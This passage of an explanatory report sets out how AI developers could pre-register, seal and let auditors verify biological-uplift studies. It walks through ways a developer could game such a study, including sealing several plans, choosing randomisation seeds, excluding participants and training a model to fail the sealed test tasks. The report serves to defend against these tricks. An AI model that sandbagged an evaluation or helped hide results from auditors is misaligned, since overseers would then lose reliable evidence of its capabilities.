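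### Writing down an override

For the study with 57 successes against 38, an adequate record might read:

- **Verdict under the rule:** Doubling not ruled out (upper limit 2.17), so stronger safeguards required.
- **Departure:** Release to vetted research institutions without them. Everyone else gets the stronger safeguards.
- **Reasons:** The institutions need the model for vaccine research, and the company logs and reviews their use.
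- **What would end it:** Any confirmed misuse, or a second study that again fails to rule out a doubling.
- **Approval:** Two named people, neither responsible for the release, five days before it.

This exception is narrow and temporary. "Other evidence suggests the risk is low" would be a much weaker reason for an exception, because the developer could write it after any study. The plan can guard against such reasons by listing the kinds that count and requiring the developer to cite evidence that existed before the trial result.

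Developers can keep such records, as Anthropic did in October 2024 when it listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. That last lapse is the most relevant to uplift, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded, among other things, that its policy needed more flexibility. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it was judging its own departures after they had happened.

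Anthropic's current policy has a better arrangement for one case. When the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also agree. A developer could require the same approval for any override that weakens safeguards after an adverse uplift result. It could also apply changes to the rule only to models whose study has not yet begun. Otherwise, it could amend the rule to avoid recording an override.

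## Registering a plan without revealing secrets or hazards

A developer can keep the sensitive details of a plan confidential and still prove later that it fixed them in advance, as long as it separates them from the parts that are safe to publish. Publishing the whole plan would be the simplest way to give outsiders a dated copy, but it could reveal an unannounced model to competitors, and it would describe exactly what participants must do and how a laboratory would recognise success.

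### What can be public from the start

| Part of the plan | Treatment | What the public entry can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, type of outcome, test, margin, decision rule | Public | The full text |
| Name of an unreleased model | Secret until launch | A code name |
| Release date | Secret until launch | "No release before the verdict" |
| Safeguards | Details confidential | "Refusals switched off" |
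| Task and materials | Hazardous | "A harmless stand-in for one laboratory stage" |
| Scoring key | Hazardous | "Pass or fail, by instrument reading" |
| Points where people are likely to fail | Hazardous | "Five stages, recorded separately" |

Knowing that a study has 250 people in each arm and uses a doubling as its margin doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The reasoning behind the sample size needs more care, because researchers often estimate a success rate for each stage, as the Active Site team did for its harmless tasks. For a more realistic task, those estimates would reveal to an attacker which stage is hardest, so the public entry should give only the overall rate.

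Commercial information also stops being sensitive sooner than hazardous information. A model's name is no longer secret once the model launches, but a description of a difficult laboratory step may be dangerous for decades.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of finished evaluations in a similar way. The Forum would normally publish the research question, the participants' background, the method of analysis and the study's limitations. It would share full threat models, which describe who might attack and how, only with trusted networks such as government agencies and selected researchers. It would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within those networks or entirely private. It would share a model's specific weaknesses only with people who need to act on them.

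The Forum's brief doesn't mention margins or decision rules. They belong in the public tier, because they are part of the method of analysis and readers can't interpret a verdict without them.

### Private entries at existing registries

The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free research platform run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, lets researchers register a plan and keep it private for up to four years, after which it becomes public (OSF help page, *Account and Security FAQ's*). Until then, outsiders who try to open it see a "page not found" notice (*Addressing Fear of Scooping on OSF Preregistrations*). The researchers can share it with chosen readers through a private link (OSF, *Leveraging View-Only Links for Private Projects and Embargoed Preregistrations on OSF*, 2024).

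OSF is closing its project workspaces, where many teams keep their files. Users cannot create new projects from 16 November 2026, and existing ones become read-only after 19 February 2027. Center for Open Science's *OSF Project Changes* confirms that delayed registrations continue as before. The Center expects to remove private projects eventually, and its slide presentation, *Changes to OSF Projects*, sets a target of at least 12 months' notice. The slides also rule out new private view-only links from 19 February 2027. That restriction appears in guidance on projects, so a developer that wants to show an auditor a delayed registration should check whether it also covers registrations.

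A four-year delay is long enough to protect nearly any commercial secret about a model. Automatic publication when the delay ends is a serious drawback for hazardous text, because a developer that forgot the date would publish its own scoring key. The developer could withdraw the entry before then. According to *Withdraw a Registration*, this permanently removes the form and files but leaves the title, the contributors and any reason they gave for withdrawing. A careful developer would therefore also choose an uninformative title.

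The Active Site team registered its trial on AsPredicted, where researchers answer nine questions and receive a dated one-page document. The entry stays private until an author publishes it, and it may never be published. One page has little room for a laboratory plan, so the team wrote a separate appendix. Hong and colleagues have since published both the appendix and the analysis plan, which was possible because the tasks were harmless stand-ins.

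Neither site lets an outsider count a company's private plans. OSF hides delayed entries completely, and AsPredicted has no searchable directory, according to ZBW's description of the service, *AsPredicted*. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins complains that many registrations remain private and that researchers abandon others. This may just be untidiness in ordinary research, but a developer could use private registration to hide plans that turned out to be inconvenient.

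### A third party and a confidential annex

A developer can instead deposit its plan with an organisation that agrees to guard it, such as a university, a specialist nonprofit or a government AI institute. The steps are simple:

1. Before the first participant starts, the developer sends the complete plan over a secure channel.
2. The depositary checks that the file opens and that no section is blank, then issues a dated receipt.
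3. It publishes the date, an entry number and whatever part of the plan is public.
4. On a date or event fixed beforehand, it gives the plan to the auditor without asking the developer's permission.

The last step makes a deposit stronger than a private registry entry, which only the developer can decide to open. However, a deposit creates another copy of the hazardous text. To reduce that risk, the developer can encrypt the file and give the key to a second organisation, so that neither the depositary nor the key holder can read the plan alone. The depositary could not then check the plan for blank sections, so the key holder would have to visit the depositary to check it.

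The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share evaluation datasets through trusted networks such as its own. The Forum would be a weaker depositary for plans, because its members are AI developers and the deposit is meant to hold them to account. A government institute is more independent and may already have secure facilities. However, an expert consulted for a RAND framework on biosecurity disclosure warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if the government promises to share it only on a need-to-know basis.

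A developer can also divide the plan into a public summary and a confidential annex, and deposit only the annex. For the invented study, the summary might read:

> Each arm has 250 novices. A novice succeeds if they get a reading above the level in Annex 2 on the task in Annex 1 within six hours. Stronger safeguards are required unless the upper 95% limit of the risk ratio is below 2.

Readers can now criticise the margin and the sample size before anyone knows the result, but they depend on the auditor to judge whether the level in Annex 2 is sensible.

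The division creates a new risk that a clause in the annex could undo a promise in the summary. For example, if the annex excluded anyone who "received substantial help from the model", the public rule would be unchanged, but the study would be unlikely to find uplift. The summary should therefore list every ground for excluding participants and state that it overrides the annex wherever the two conflict.

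### Sealing the plan with a hash

A developer that doesn't want to give anyone the annex can still commit itself to the contents by using a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces the digital fingerprints in the AEA registry's log. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash.

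To seal a plan:

1. The developer saves the finished plan and has a computer generate a random string, r, of 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.
2. It joins the two and computes h = SHA-256(plan ‖ r), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. Before the first participant starts, it publishes h in a dated public entry at a registry it does not control.
4. After the study, it gives the auditor the plan and r.
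5. The auditor joins them and recomputes the hash. If the answer is h, the developer had this exact plan on the registered date.

The random string prevents guessing. Plans often follow a template, and much of the text may already be public. Suppose that a competitor knows everything except the margin (40 plausible values), the sample size (400), the release date (365) and the model version (50). That leaves

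40 × 400 × 365 × 50 = 292 million

possible plans. An ordinary computer could hash them all within hours, and the one that matched h would reveal the release date. With the random string added, the competitor must also guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

The length of r must also be fixed in advance. If a plan ends with "margin = 2" and r begins with 0, the developer could later move the boundary by one character and claim that the margin was 20, because the joined text and its hash would be the same. The developer can't do this if everyone knows in advance that r is the last 64 characters.

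To replace the plan with a completely different one, a developer would need two plans with the same hash. The fastest known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸. All the world's Bitcoin miners compute very roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, and at that rate the search would take about ten billion years.

Everyday mistakes are a much greater danger than code-breaking. Opening and resaving a document can change hidden data in the file and therefore its hash, so the developer must keep the original file untouched. It must also keep r, since nobody can verify the plan without it. A developer with an unwelcome result might deliberately lose the file or r. The registry's rules should treat a plan as unregistered if the developer can't produce both, or require a depositary to hold a copy of r.

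It is also better to hash each part of a plan separately, with its own random string. With one hash for everything, the developer would have to show an auditor the whole plan to prove any of it. With separate hashes, it could show the analysis to a statistician and the task to a biologist, while keeping the release date secret until launch. Publishing a hash of the model's files similarly commits the developer to one version without naming it.

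### What a matching hash doesn't prove

A hash will match even if the developer sealed only the sentence "We will analyse the results appropriately". Maziarz, writing on the philosophy of pre-registration, quotes an ideal from Wicherts and colleagues that a plan should be specific (every step is described in detail), precise (each step can be read in only one way) and exhaustive (it excludes any other steps). A hash can't establish any of these, because it can be computed for any text, regardless of content.

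A registered hash proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, not that the developer wrote it before seeing data. The developer could already have tested 30 people by then. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence of when the participants started, such as their dated consent forms.

### Several sealed plans

The most serious weakness is that a developer can seal more than one plan for the same study. In the invented study with 250 people in each arm, the upper 95% limit of the risk ratio was 2.17. Suppose the developer had sealed four plans, identical except for the margin.

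| Sealed plan | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | Not ruled out, so safeguards required |
| B | 2 | Not ruled out, so safeguards required |
| C | 2.5 | Ruled out |
| D | 3 | Ruled out |

The developer opens plan C and never mentions the others. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but the developer in effect chose its margin after seeing the result.

Publishing the margin and the decision rule would prevent this particular trick. The developer could still seal several versions of whatever remains confidential, such as the outcome or the level that counts as success. The rule-out test clears a model exactly at the margin 2.5% of the time. With 20 sealed outcomes and independent tests, the chance that at least one clears it is

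1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

For related outcomes the figure would be lower, but it could still be many times the advertised 2.5%.

The remedy is to number the entries and require the developer to account for all of them. An outside registry gives each developer a single series, starting at 1, and publishes the number, date and hash of every entry while the contents stay sealed. Before the developer can rely on any plan, the auditor must know what happened to all the others that it sealed before the release decision. The public log might look like this:

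| Entry | Date | Public description | Status when the developer seeks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Pilot, 20 people in each arm | Opened; results given to the auditor |
| 2 | 6 April | Main study, 250 in each arm | Opened; result used for the verdict |
| 3 | 20 April | Amendment to entry 2 | Opened; made before anyone saw results by arm |
| 4 | 21 April | Main study, different outcome | Not opened |

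In this example, the developer can't yet use entry 2 to support release. Entry 4 may be an abandoned idea or a convenient alternative, and nobody outside the company can tell which until the auditor reads it. The developer can keep an abandoned plan from the public, but the log should state that the plan was abandoned, when, and what data the developer had seen by then.

The registry can make the series harder to alter by including each entry's hash in the text it hashes for the next entry. Anyone who removed or changed entry 2 would then also have to change entries 3 and 4, and people who had saved the old hashes would notice.

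A developer might try to seal alternative plans elsewhere, perhaps through a contractor. The auditor can prevent this without searching every registry by announcing beforehand that only plans in the numbered series will count, so a plan sealed elsewhere is useless to the developer. This rule doesn't stop a developer from running an unregistered study and starting again if it dislikes the result.

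### Who may read the hazardous annex

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so access should depend on what each reader has to check. The statistician needs to know whether the outcome is recorded as pass or fail or as a score, but can check the calculations without knowing what anyone did in the laboratory. A biologist has to read the task and the scoring key to judge whether they represent a real obstacle. Neither needs to know the release date. Ethics and biosafety committees need to see the task and the materials because they have to protect the participants and the public.

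The Frontier Model Forum includes other AI developers in the trusted networks for sharing sensitive methods. That makes sense for shared safety research, where several companies may want to use the same test. But a competitor checking one company's plan has a commercial interest in the outcome and no special need to see the task. The Forum also advises keeping fully specified threat models mostly private, even within trusted networks, when the possible harm is very large. In those cases, two or three vetted reviewers may be enough, as long as the developer doesn't choose all of them.

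### Deciding what to publish

Someone also has to decide which details go into the annex. The warning about governments appears in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), which RAND's Meselson Center developed for its own research on biological threats. The framework cites al-Qaeda, whose deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications and copied methods from scientific papers, though the planned large-scale release never happened.

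Under the RAND framework, researchers fill in a short form when they submit their proposal. The form usually takes less than half an hour and covers any hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. They complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. They repeat both forms before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

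The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood and the consequences of misuse. The combination places the project in one of four groups:

| Risk group | Usual decision |
|---|---|
| Low | No restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous methods or data |
| High | Share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 give an intermediate risk. Atanda and colleagues caution that such a grid works badly for rare disasters. It can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Uplift studies often involve hazards like these, so reviewers should discuss each one individually instead of relying on the score.

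For a registered study, the detailed review has to come earlier than RAND's timetable requires, because someone may copy a public summary within a day of its posting, and a review eight weeks later can't undo that. With a standing protocol, reviewers can do most of this work before the model exists and then examine only the short entry for that model.

RAND's leadership can consult an independent group of experts on difficult cases, but the final decision stays inside the centre. This arrangement would be weak for a company whose own product is being tested, because a reviewer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. The Active Site team used an outside board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised it. The board's members came from academia, biosecurity and government, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.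 Two of the ten members represented funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, so the board was not wholly independent of the industry.

Some disclosures should depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold a tested model's name if the findings exposed a weakness attackers could exploit, and release such details once the weakness is fixed or after a set period, perhaps 12 months. It also notes that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level when a model has crossed a threshold. But if each developer decides what to disclose after seeing its own results, the public record will contain detailed studies of safe models and little about dangerous ones.

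The plan can prevent much of that by listing what the developer will publish whatever the result. A reasonable minimum would be the verdict, the number of participants, and the risk ratio with its interval. Reviewers can approve an empty results table before the study starts, and any later removal should leave a visible gap with a dated explanation. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. This would suit rule-out tests well, because the developer is asking others to accept a claim of safety, and if the claim is true, the details of the evaluation are less likely to help an attacker.

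### Whether a public margin can be misused

Publishing the margin reveals how much uplift a developer tolerates, but attackers probably can't do much with that information. An attacker wants to know which model helps most and how to get past its safeguards, and can't learn either from a margin of 2. Companies already publish their thresholds in words, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out a core threshold on which the Forum sees industry agreement emerging. Amazon has also published numerical criteria.

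The verdict is more sensitive than the margin because announcing that a named model more than doubles novices' success could attract people who would misuse it, particularly if anyone can download the model. If the model has not been released, the developer can add safeguards before publishing the result.

A better objection is that developers could train towards the test. Keeping the margin from the public would not prevent this, since the developer knows its own margin. A developer might keep adjusting its model until the estimated uplift falls just below 2. If this makes the model less useful to attackers in general, the threshold has achieved its purpose. It is a problem if the model gets worse at the study's task but remains just as helpful with similar ones. A developer needs the task and the scoring key to do that deliberately.

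The training team should therefore not see the annex, and ideally nobody at the company should until the model is final. An outside group could write several tasks of similar difficulty, seal them, and pick one only after the developer has published a hash of the model's files. The pick has to be random, using a method neither side can influence.

The Active Site trial assigned participants to arms using the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's "randomness beacon", which publishes a new random number every minute. The team registered in advance the times whose numbers it would use. Nobody could know those numbers beforehand, and anyone can now repeat the calculation. A plan could use the same beacon to choose one of 12 tasks, by specifying the first number published after noon on the day after the model's hash is registered. If a developer had secretly trained its model to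 fail two of the 12 tasks, the draw would pick one of those only a sixth of the time.

Writing 12 tasks of equal difficulty would take much more work than writing one, and a laboratory might manage only three or four. Even two would help with a retest like Amazon's, because scenarios unknown to the training team would better test whether the correction worked beyond the original ones.

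## What an auditor could check

A dated plan is useful only if someone later compares it with what the developer did. In medicine, people usually didn't make this comparison. An auditor of an uplift study could work in the order below, because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, recomputing a verdict achieves little if the developer ran a second study and didn't report it.

| Step | Main evidence | Problem it could reveal |
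|---|---|---|
| 1. Date the plan | Registry receipt, first consent form, database log | The developer wrote the plan after seeing data |
| 2. Account for every study | Numbered registrations, ethics approvals, payments to participants | An abandoned study |
| 3. Identify the model and its safeguards | Hash of the model's files, server logs | Participants used a weaker or more restricted version |
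| 4. Replay the randomisation | Participant list, program, public random number | Someone chose who went into which arm |
| 5. Compare outcomes | Plan and report | A missing or substituted outcome |
| 6. Classify deviations | Dated amendments | A change made with the results in view |
| 7. Rerun the code | Raw data and analysis code | Mistakes or altered records |
| 8. Recompute the verdict | The decision rule | A verdict that the rule does not support |
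| 9. Trace what followed | Release records, list of active safeguards | The developer ignored the verdict |

### Dates and missing studies

The registration has to come before the first participant starts, and the analysis plan before anyone learns who was in which arm. Hong and colleagues give the AsPredicted numbers for both registrations, 235922 for the Active Site trial and 249463 for the analysis plan, so an outsider knows which entries to look for. An auditor with access to the study's database could also read its log, which should show when someone first opened the list of assignments.

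An auditor can use a registry's log to date a plan but not the data. The registry's digital fingerprints may also be weak. For an analysis plan added to one trial on 1 October 2025, the AEA RCT Registry lists fingerprints from two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with matching fingerprints for each function, so a new register should use SHA-256.

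An auditor can look for unregistered studies by comparing the register with records of recruitment, consent and payment, which are hard to avoid creating when running a study. If 620 people received payment and the registered studies account for 540, the auditor can ask what the other 80 did. The auditor can also check ethics board approvals and records of who used the model.

Participants can also be missing from a study's results. Gupta and colleagues report that more than 2,000 people signed up for the Amazon study, but only 527 were "usable". Most of the others presumably failed the entry requirements or never took part. But an auditor would want to know how many people started and were then judged unusable, which group they were in, and who decided.

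### Which model the participants used

If the developer registered a hash of the model's files, the auditor can compare it with a hash of the files on the server. Server logs should then show that every participant's questions went to that version. The auditor can also resend a sample of the participants' questions to the model with the same settings. The answers will rarely match word for word, but a clear difference in quality or in the number of refusals would need an explanation.

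The same records show which safeguards were active. If the plan states that refusals were off, the auditor can search the conversations for refusals. This check is easiest when the developer runs the model itself. Active Site used other companies' models, so an outsider has to rely on the team's account that the filters were off.

An auditor could also check whether people in the internet arm, the comparison group, used AI. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI summaries on its laptops and network, but in exit surveys 4 of the 76 people in that arm reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without those four and reached the same conclusions. An auditor could compare the survey answers with the browsing logs, although the logs would not show chatbot use on a private phone at home.

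### Replaying the randomisation

Researchers usually use a computer program to assign people to study arms. The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same assignments. Someone who can choose the seed can therefore try many and keep the one that gives the assignments they like best.

Suppose 20 of the 80 people in the original invented study are unusually capable. Without a model, each of them has a 45% chance of success, and everyone else has a 5% chance. A fair draw puts about ten of the 20 in each arm. It puts 16 or more in the internet arm only about once in 530 draws, but a computer can try 530 seeds in a moment.

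With that assignment, the internet arm would expect

16 × 0.45 + 24 × 0.05 = 8.4 successes.

If the model doubles everyone's chances, the model arm would expect

4 × 0.90 + 36 × 0.10 = 7.2 successes.

The model would appear to make people slightly worse at the task. The analysis could follow the registered plan exactly, and an auditor would discover the trick only by checking the seed.

A public randomness beacon, such as the one Active Site used from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, prevents this by supplying a seed that the researchers cannot choose. Each of its numbers is a string of 512 random bits, according to NIST's description. To use it:

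1. The researchers fix the list of participants and register its hash.
2. They register the program that will make the assignments and the exact future time whose number it will use.
3. When that time comes, they feed the beacon's number into the program.
4. An auditor later looks up the number, runs the same program on the same list, and compares the result with the arms people were actually in.

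The Active Site team registered its times on AsPredicted, and its program is public. The statistician ran the draw separately for the morning and afternoon sessions because each had limited laboratory space.

The first step is easy to overlook, but without it the developer could remove people from the list after seeing the beacon's number, and each removal would give it a new draw. There are 3,160 ways to remove two people from a list of 80, which is enough to find an assignment as lopsided as the one above. The developer must also register a single beacon time for each draw, or it could pick the most convenient number afterwards.

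Users of a beacon must also trust whoever runs it. The mathematician Roger Colbeck told *Science News*, in *There's no cheating this random number generator*, that the worst failure would be someone guessing the numbers in advance. NIST's format makes later tampering difficult because the beacon signs each number and links it to the earlier ones by a hash. *Science News* describes a newer design that spreads the trust across three institutions, which together run five linked hash chains. In an uplift study, a corrupt beacon is much less likely than a participant list that nobody froze.

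### Outcomes and deviations

The auditor next lists every outcome in the plan and looks for each one in the report, as the COMPare team did for medical trials. This is fairly simple for Active Site because the analysis plan labels its outcomes: one primary outcome, four secondary ones for the individual tasks, and five exploratory measures of how long people took to succeed.

The auditor then classifies each difference by what the people who made it could have known and by whether it changes the verdict. In the version of the invented study with 250 people per arm, the upper limit of the risk ratio was 2.17, and the rule cleared the model only if this limit was below 2. If the developer excludes seven of the 57 successful participants for "not following instructions", the limit falls to 1.99, which reverses the verdict.

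| Deviation | What the decision-makers knew | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The study moves to a different room | No results | Notes it |
| The cut-off for success changes after an instrument fault | The overall success rate, but not the arms | Reports the verdict under both cut-offs |
| The developer excludes seven successful participants | Results by arm | Uses the registered analysis for the verdict |
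| A planned outcome is missing from the report | Unclear | Withholds approval until the developer supplies it |

Some changes to the data happen before the analysis begins. In the Amazon study, each participant had a facilitator who reviewed the participant's finished plan and removed phrases such as "the LLM told me". It was right to try to keep the graders from knowing who had used the model, and this editing helped, but the people changing the text to be graded could tell the arms apart. An auditor could compare the plans before and after editing, or have someone outside the study do so for a sample.

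Amazon's grading rules required an extra expert when two ratings of a plan differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scales, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimated probability. An auditor could also use the list of ratings to confirm that an extra expert was used in all of these cases and no others.

### Rerunning the analysis

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain substantial coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. An auditor should therefore run the developer's code from the raw files and also write the main test independently, because rerunning faulty code reproduces its errors.

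The auditor needs to check the raw files against their source. In the invented study, changing six successes in the model arm to failures would lower the upper limit to 1.97 and clear the model. An auditor who compares a random 50 of the 500 results with the instrument's own files has only a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six changes. Checking about 200 results would raise that chance to 95%. When the results are instrument readings, the auditor might as well check all 500.

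Once the data are sound, applying the decision rule should take minutes. If two competent people can apply the same rule to the same data and reach different verdicts, the plan was not specific enough. Amazon's rule, for example, requires a statistically significant gain after a Bonferroni correction, but Gupta and colleagues do not state how many comparisons the correction covers.

In the biological field, participants wrote a plan with five graded sections. Each section had five measures and the whole plan had another four, for a total of 29. Correcting for those 29 would require a p-value below 0.0017. Correcting for both comparisons in all four fields would mean about 200 tests and require a p-value below roughly 0.00025. A p-value of 0.001 would therefore pass only if the correction were limited to the 29 measures.

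Finally, the auditor checks how the developer acted on the verdict: when it released the model, which safeguards were on, and whether it recorded any override beforehand. Gupta and colleagues make some of this easier by listing recommendations with priorities. They gave high priority to investigating the radiological uplift and retesting the model, and medium priority to finding out why the model helped people reach expert-level nuclear plans in a "calibration test". The paper reports the mitigation and the retest but not what happened to the other recommendations, and it does not describe the calibration test. An auditor could ask for the record that closed each recommendation.

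### What an outsider can check today

Nobody outside the Active Site or Amazon teams can carry out all nine steps using the published papers.

| Check | Active Site | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the plan | Two numbered registrations | No registry entry or dated plan |
| Other studies | No complete list | No complete list |
| Model and safeguards | Model families and dates of new releases; safeguards off, on the team's word | Unnamed model, tested before release |
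| Randomisation | Public program and registered times, but a full replay needs the participant list | No procedure beyond balancing the groups by experience with chatbots |
| Planned outcomes | Public analysis plan | Only the criteria in the paper |
| Deviations | Five disclosed | None mentioned |
| Code and data | Public code; the paper's data statement links to the plans but no participant-level dataset | Neither |
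| Verdict | No decision rule | Published rule, but no number of comparisons |
| What followed | Not applicable, since Active Site is not a developer | Safeguards and a retest, without data |

Active Site's study allows far more checking. Anyone can recompute its main test from the counts in the paper, even without a dataset. But the plan documents are on Active Site's own website, so an outsider still has to confirm that they match the versions it registered.

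The Amazon paper gives different totals for its expert raters, as well as for its participants. The methods section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but the conclusion gives 67.

The two figures for raters agree if the 11 radiological experts and the 11 nuclear experts were the same people:

12 chemical + 12 biological + 11 radiological and nuclear + 32 operational = 67.

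Gupta and colleagues write that these two groups "largely coincided", so this is probably the explanation. That would be innocent, and the difference has no obvious effect on the results. But readers have to guess, and a list of anonymous rater codes would have made that unnecessary. The paper gives no similar explanation for the difference of four in its participant counts.

### Four levels of transparency

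*Principles and Guidelines* offers a way to grade how much of a study others can check. It has four levels:

- **Disclosure:** the researchers report whether they followed each practice, such as pre-registration, and how.
- **Sharing:** they deposit the plan, data, code and materials where others can use them.
- **Verification:** an independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that the registration came before data collection.
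- **Repeatability:** independent researchers test whether the finding holds up.

Most of the nine steps belong to verification. Repeatability goes further. Others can run the same analysis on the same data, try a different reasonable analysis of those data, or repeat the study with new participants. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. When researchers repeated studies with new data, the effects were typically less than half as large as the original ones.

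When a decision rule has a numerical margin, the choice of analysis can change the verdict. Two analysts may agree that a model helps novices, yet one may put the upper limit on uplift above a margin of 2 and the other below it. An auditor could therefore run a few reasonable alternatives to the registered analysis and report how many would change the verdict. The registered analysis would still determine the verdict, but readers would know how much the result depended on that choice.

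Under the guidelines, researchers should also register one primary outcome, the smallest effect the study can detect, and the threshold for practical significance. They should write down each hypothesis with its expected direction and size, the rules for excluding people, the scoring criteria, and the ways the study might fail. During the study, they should log deviations as they occur. For randomisation, they should record the software, the seed, who ran it, and when it happened relative to enrolment.

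This would give an auditor nearly everything needed for the first seven steps. It is less useful for the eighth, because none of the 33 guidelines covers stating what verdict follows if the confidence interval includes the threshold. A developer could follow all of them and still wait until after the study to decide what an inconclusive result means. The guidelines are also new, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

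The second level suits uplift studies poorly because it requires open sharing of materials that may be hazardous. A developer could share them with an auditor instead of the public. Strictly speaking, the study would then miss the second level, because each of the first three levels builds on the one before. But an outsider would have verified more of it than of many studies whose data are online but unread. It would be fairer to report what the public can see separately from what an independent party has confirmed.

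STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers six areas: how a test relates to a threat, how developers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. Gupta and colleagues cite its finding that no model report satisfied the criteria. But as *Principles and Guidelines* points out, STREAM focuses on benchmarks and excludes randomised trials. It includes some good advice about comparison groups, but its criteria do not require developers to keep the seed, the number of people who dropped out or the date of unblinding. A developer could therefore report its benchmarks to the full standard and still leave an auditor unable to check its uplift study.

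### Who could give an auditor access

In the United States, an auditor needs the developer's permission for most of these checks. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* reports that the country lacks a comprehensive federal regime requiring outside audits, review before release or incident reporting. It recommends that the government license private auditors and define the safety outcomes the auditors enforce. When audits are voluntary, a developer can replace an auditor who finds too many problems, and licensing could help with this.

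California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose publicly how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not require them to hire an auditor or write an analysis plan.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The code lists human uplift studies among the possible methods and calls for attention to sample size and statistical power, but it does not require developers to register an analysis plan. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can request documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Its powers to enforce these rules on general-purpose models date from August 2026. A request for documents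 could presumably include a sealed analysis plan, if the developer wrote one.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Either company can withdraw its promise. How much such an evaluator could audit depends on the terms of access. An evaluator who is allowed to test the model but not open the study's database could complete step 3 and little else. To be useful here, the terms would need to cover the registered plans, the participants' data, the payment records and the company's log of overrides.

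### What a clean audit leaves open

A study can pass all nine steps and still answer the important question poorly. An auditor can confirm that participants attempted the registered task, but not that the task resembles what an attacker would have to do. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, tested each stage separately, and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. At Amazon, experts estimated how likely written plans were to succeed, but nobody could ethically test those estimates by carrying out the plans.

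An auditor can check in the logs how much participants used the model, but cannot establish that they got as much out of it as a determined person would. In the Active Site trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and 40% of people in the model arm never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not significantly more successful in the one task where the team tested this. That might be because the models could not have helped much more, or because four hours of training had not taught people how to ask. The logs fit both explanations, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

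An auditor could ask a skilled user to put the same problems to the same model. If the skilled user got much better answers, the trial probably understated what the model could do. If not, the trial could still have understated it, because a more skilled attacker might do better.

An auditor can confirm that the developer chose a doubling as its margin before the study began, find the calculation behind that choice, and check the arithmetic. If the calculation assumes that ten people a year would attempt an attack, the auditor can ask for the basis of that number. But an audit cannot determine how much added risk is acceptable. The audit report should therefore state that the auditor checked the verdict against the developer's margin and did not approve the margin itself. Otherwise, a developer could present a clean audit as an independent finding that its model is safe.
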